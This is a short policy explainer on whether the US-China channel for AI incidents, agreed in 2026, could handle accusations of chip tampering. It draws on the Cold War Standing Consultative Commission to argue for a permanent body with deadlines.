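### Could the US-China channel carry a complaint?

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two governments haven't publicly defined an incident. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel in November as a way for either side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what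 would happen after an alert.

A tampering complaint is a different kind of message because it accuses the recipient of interfering with its chips. The public descriptions include no obligation for the recipient to answer, preserve the chips or admit inspectors. Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The article mentions no procedure for complaints.

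One side might also suspend the channel during a serious dispute. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have rarely used it since.

The channel could still help when speed matters more than proof. A government that finds its chips failing could ask whether the other side is responsible before it retaliates, and a custodian could report sabotage before the next inspection. Complaints about tampering need a permanent body with deadlines and technical staff. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle questions about compliance with their first strategic arms agreements. It met in private, which let each side explain suspicious activity without a public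 accusation. But the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar went unresolved for years, so a chip commission would need a deadline after which the agreed response begins even if the two sides still disagree.
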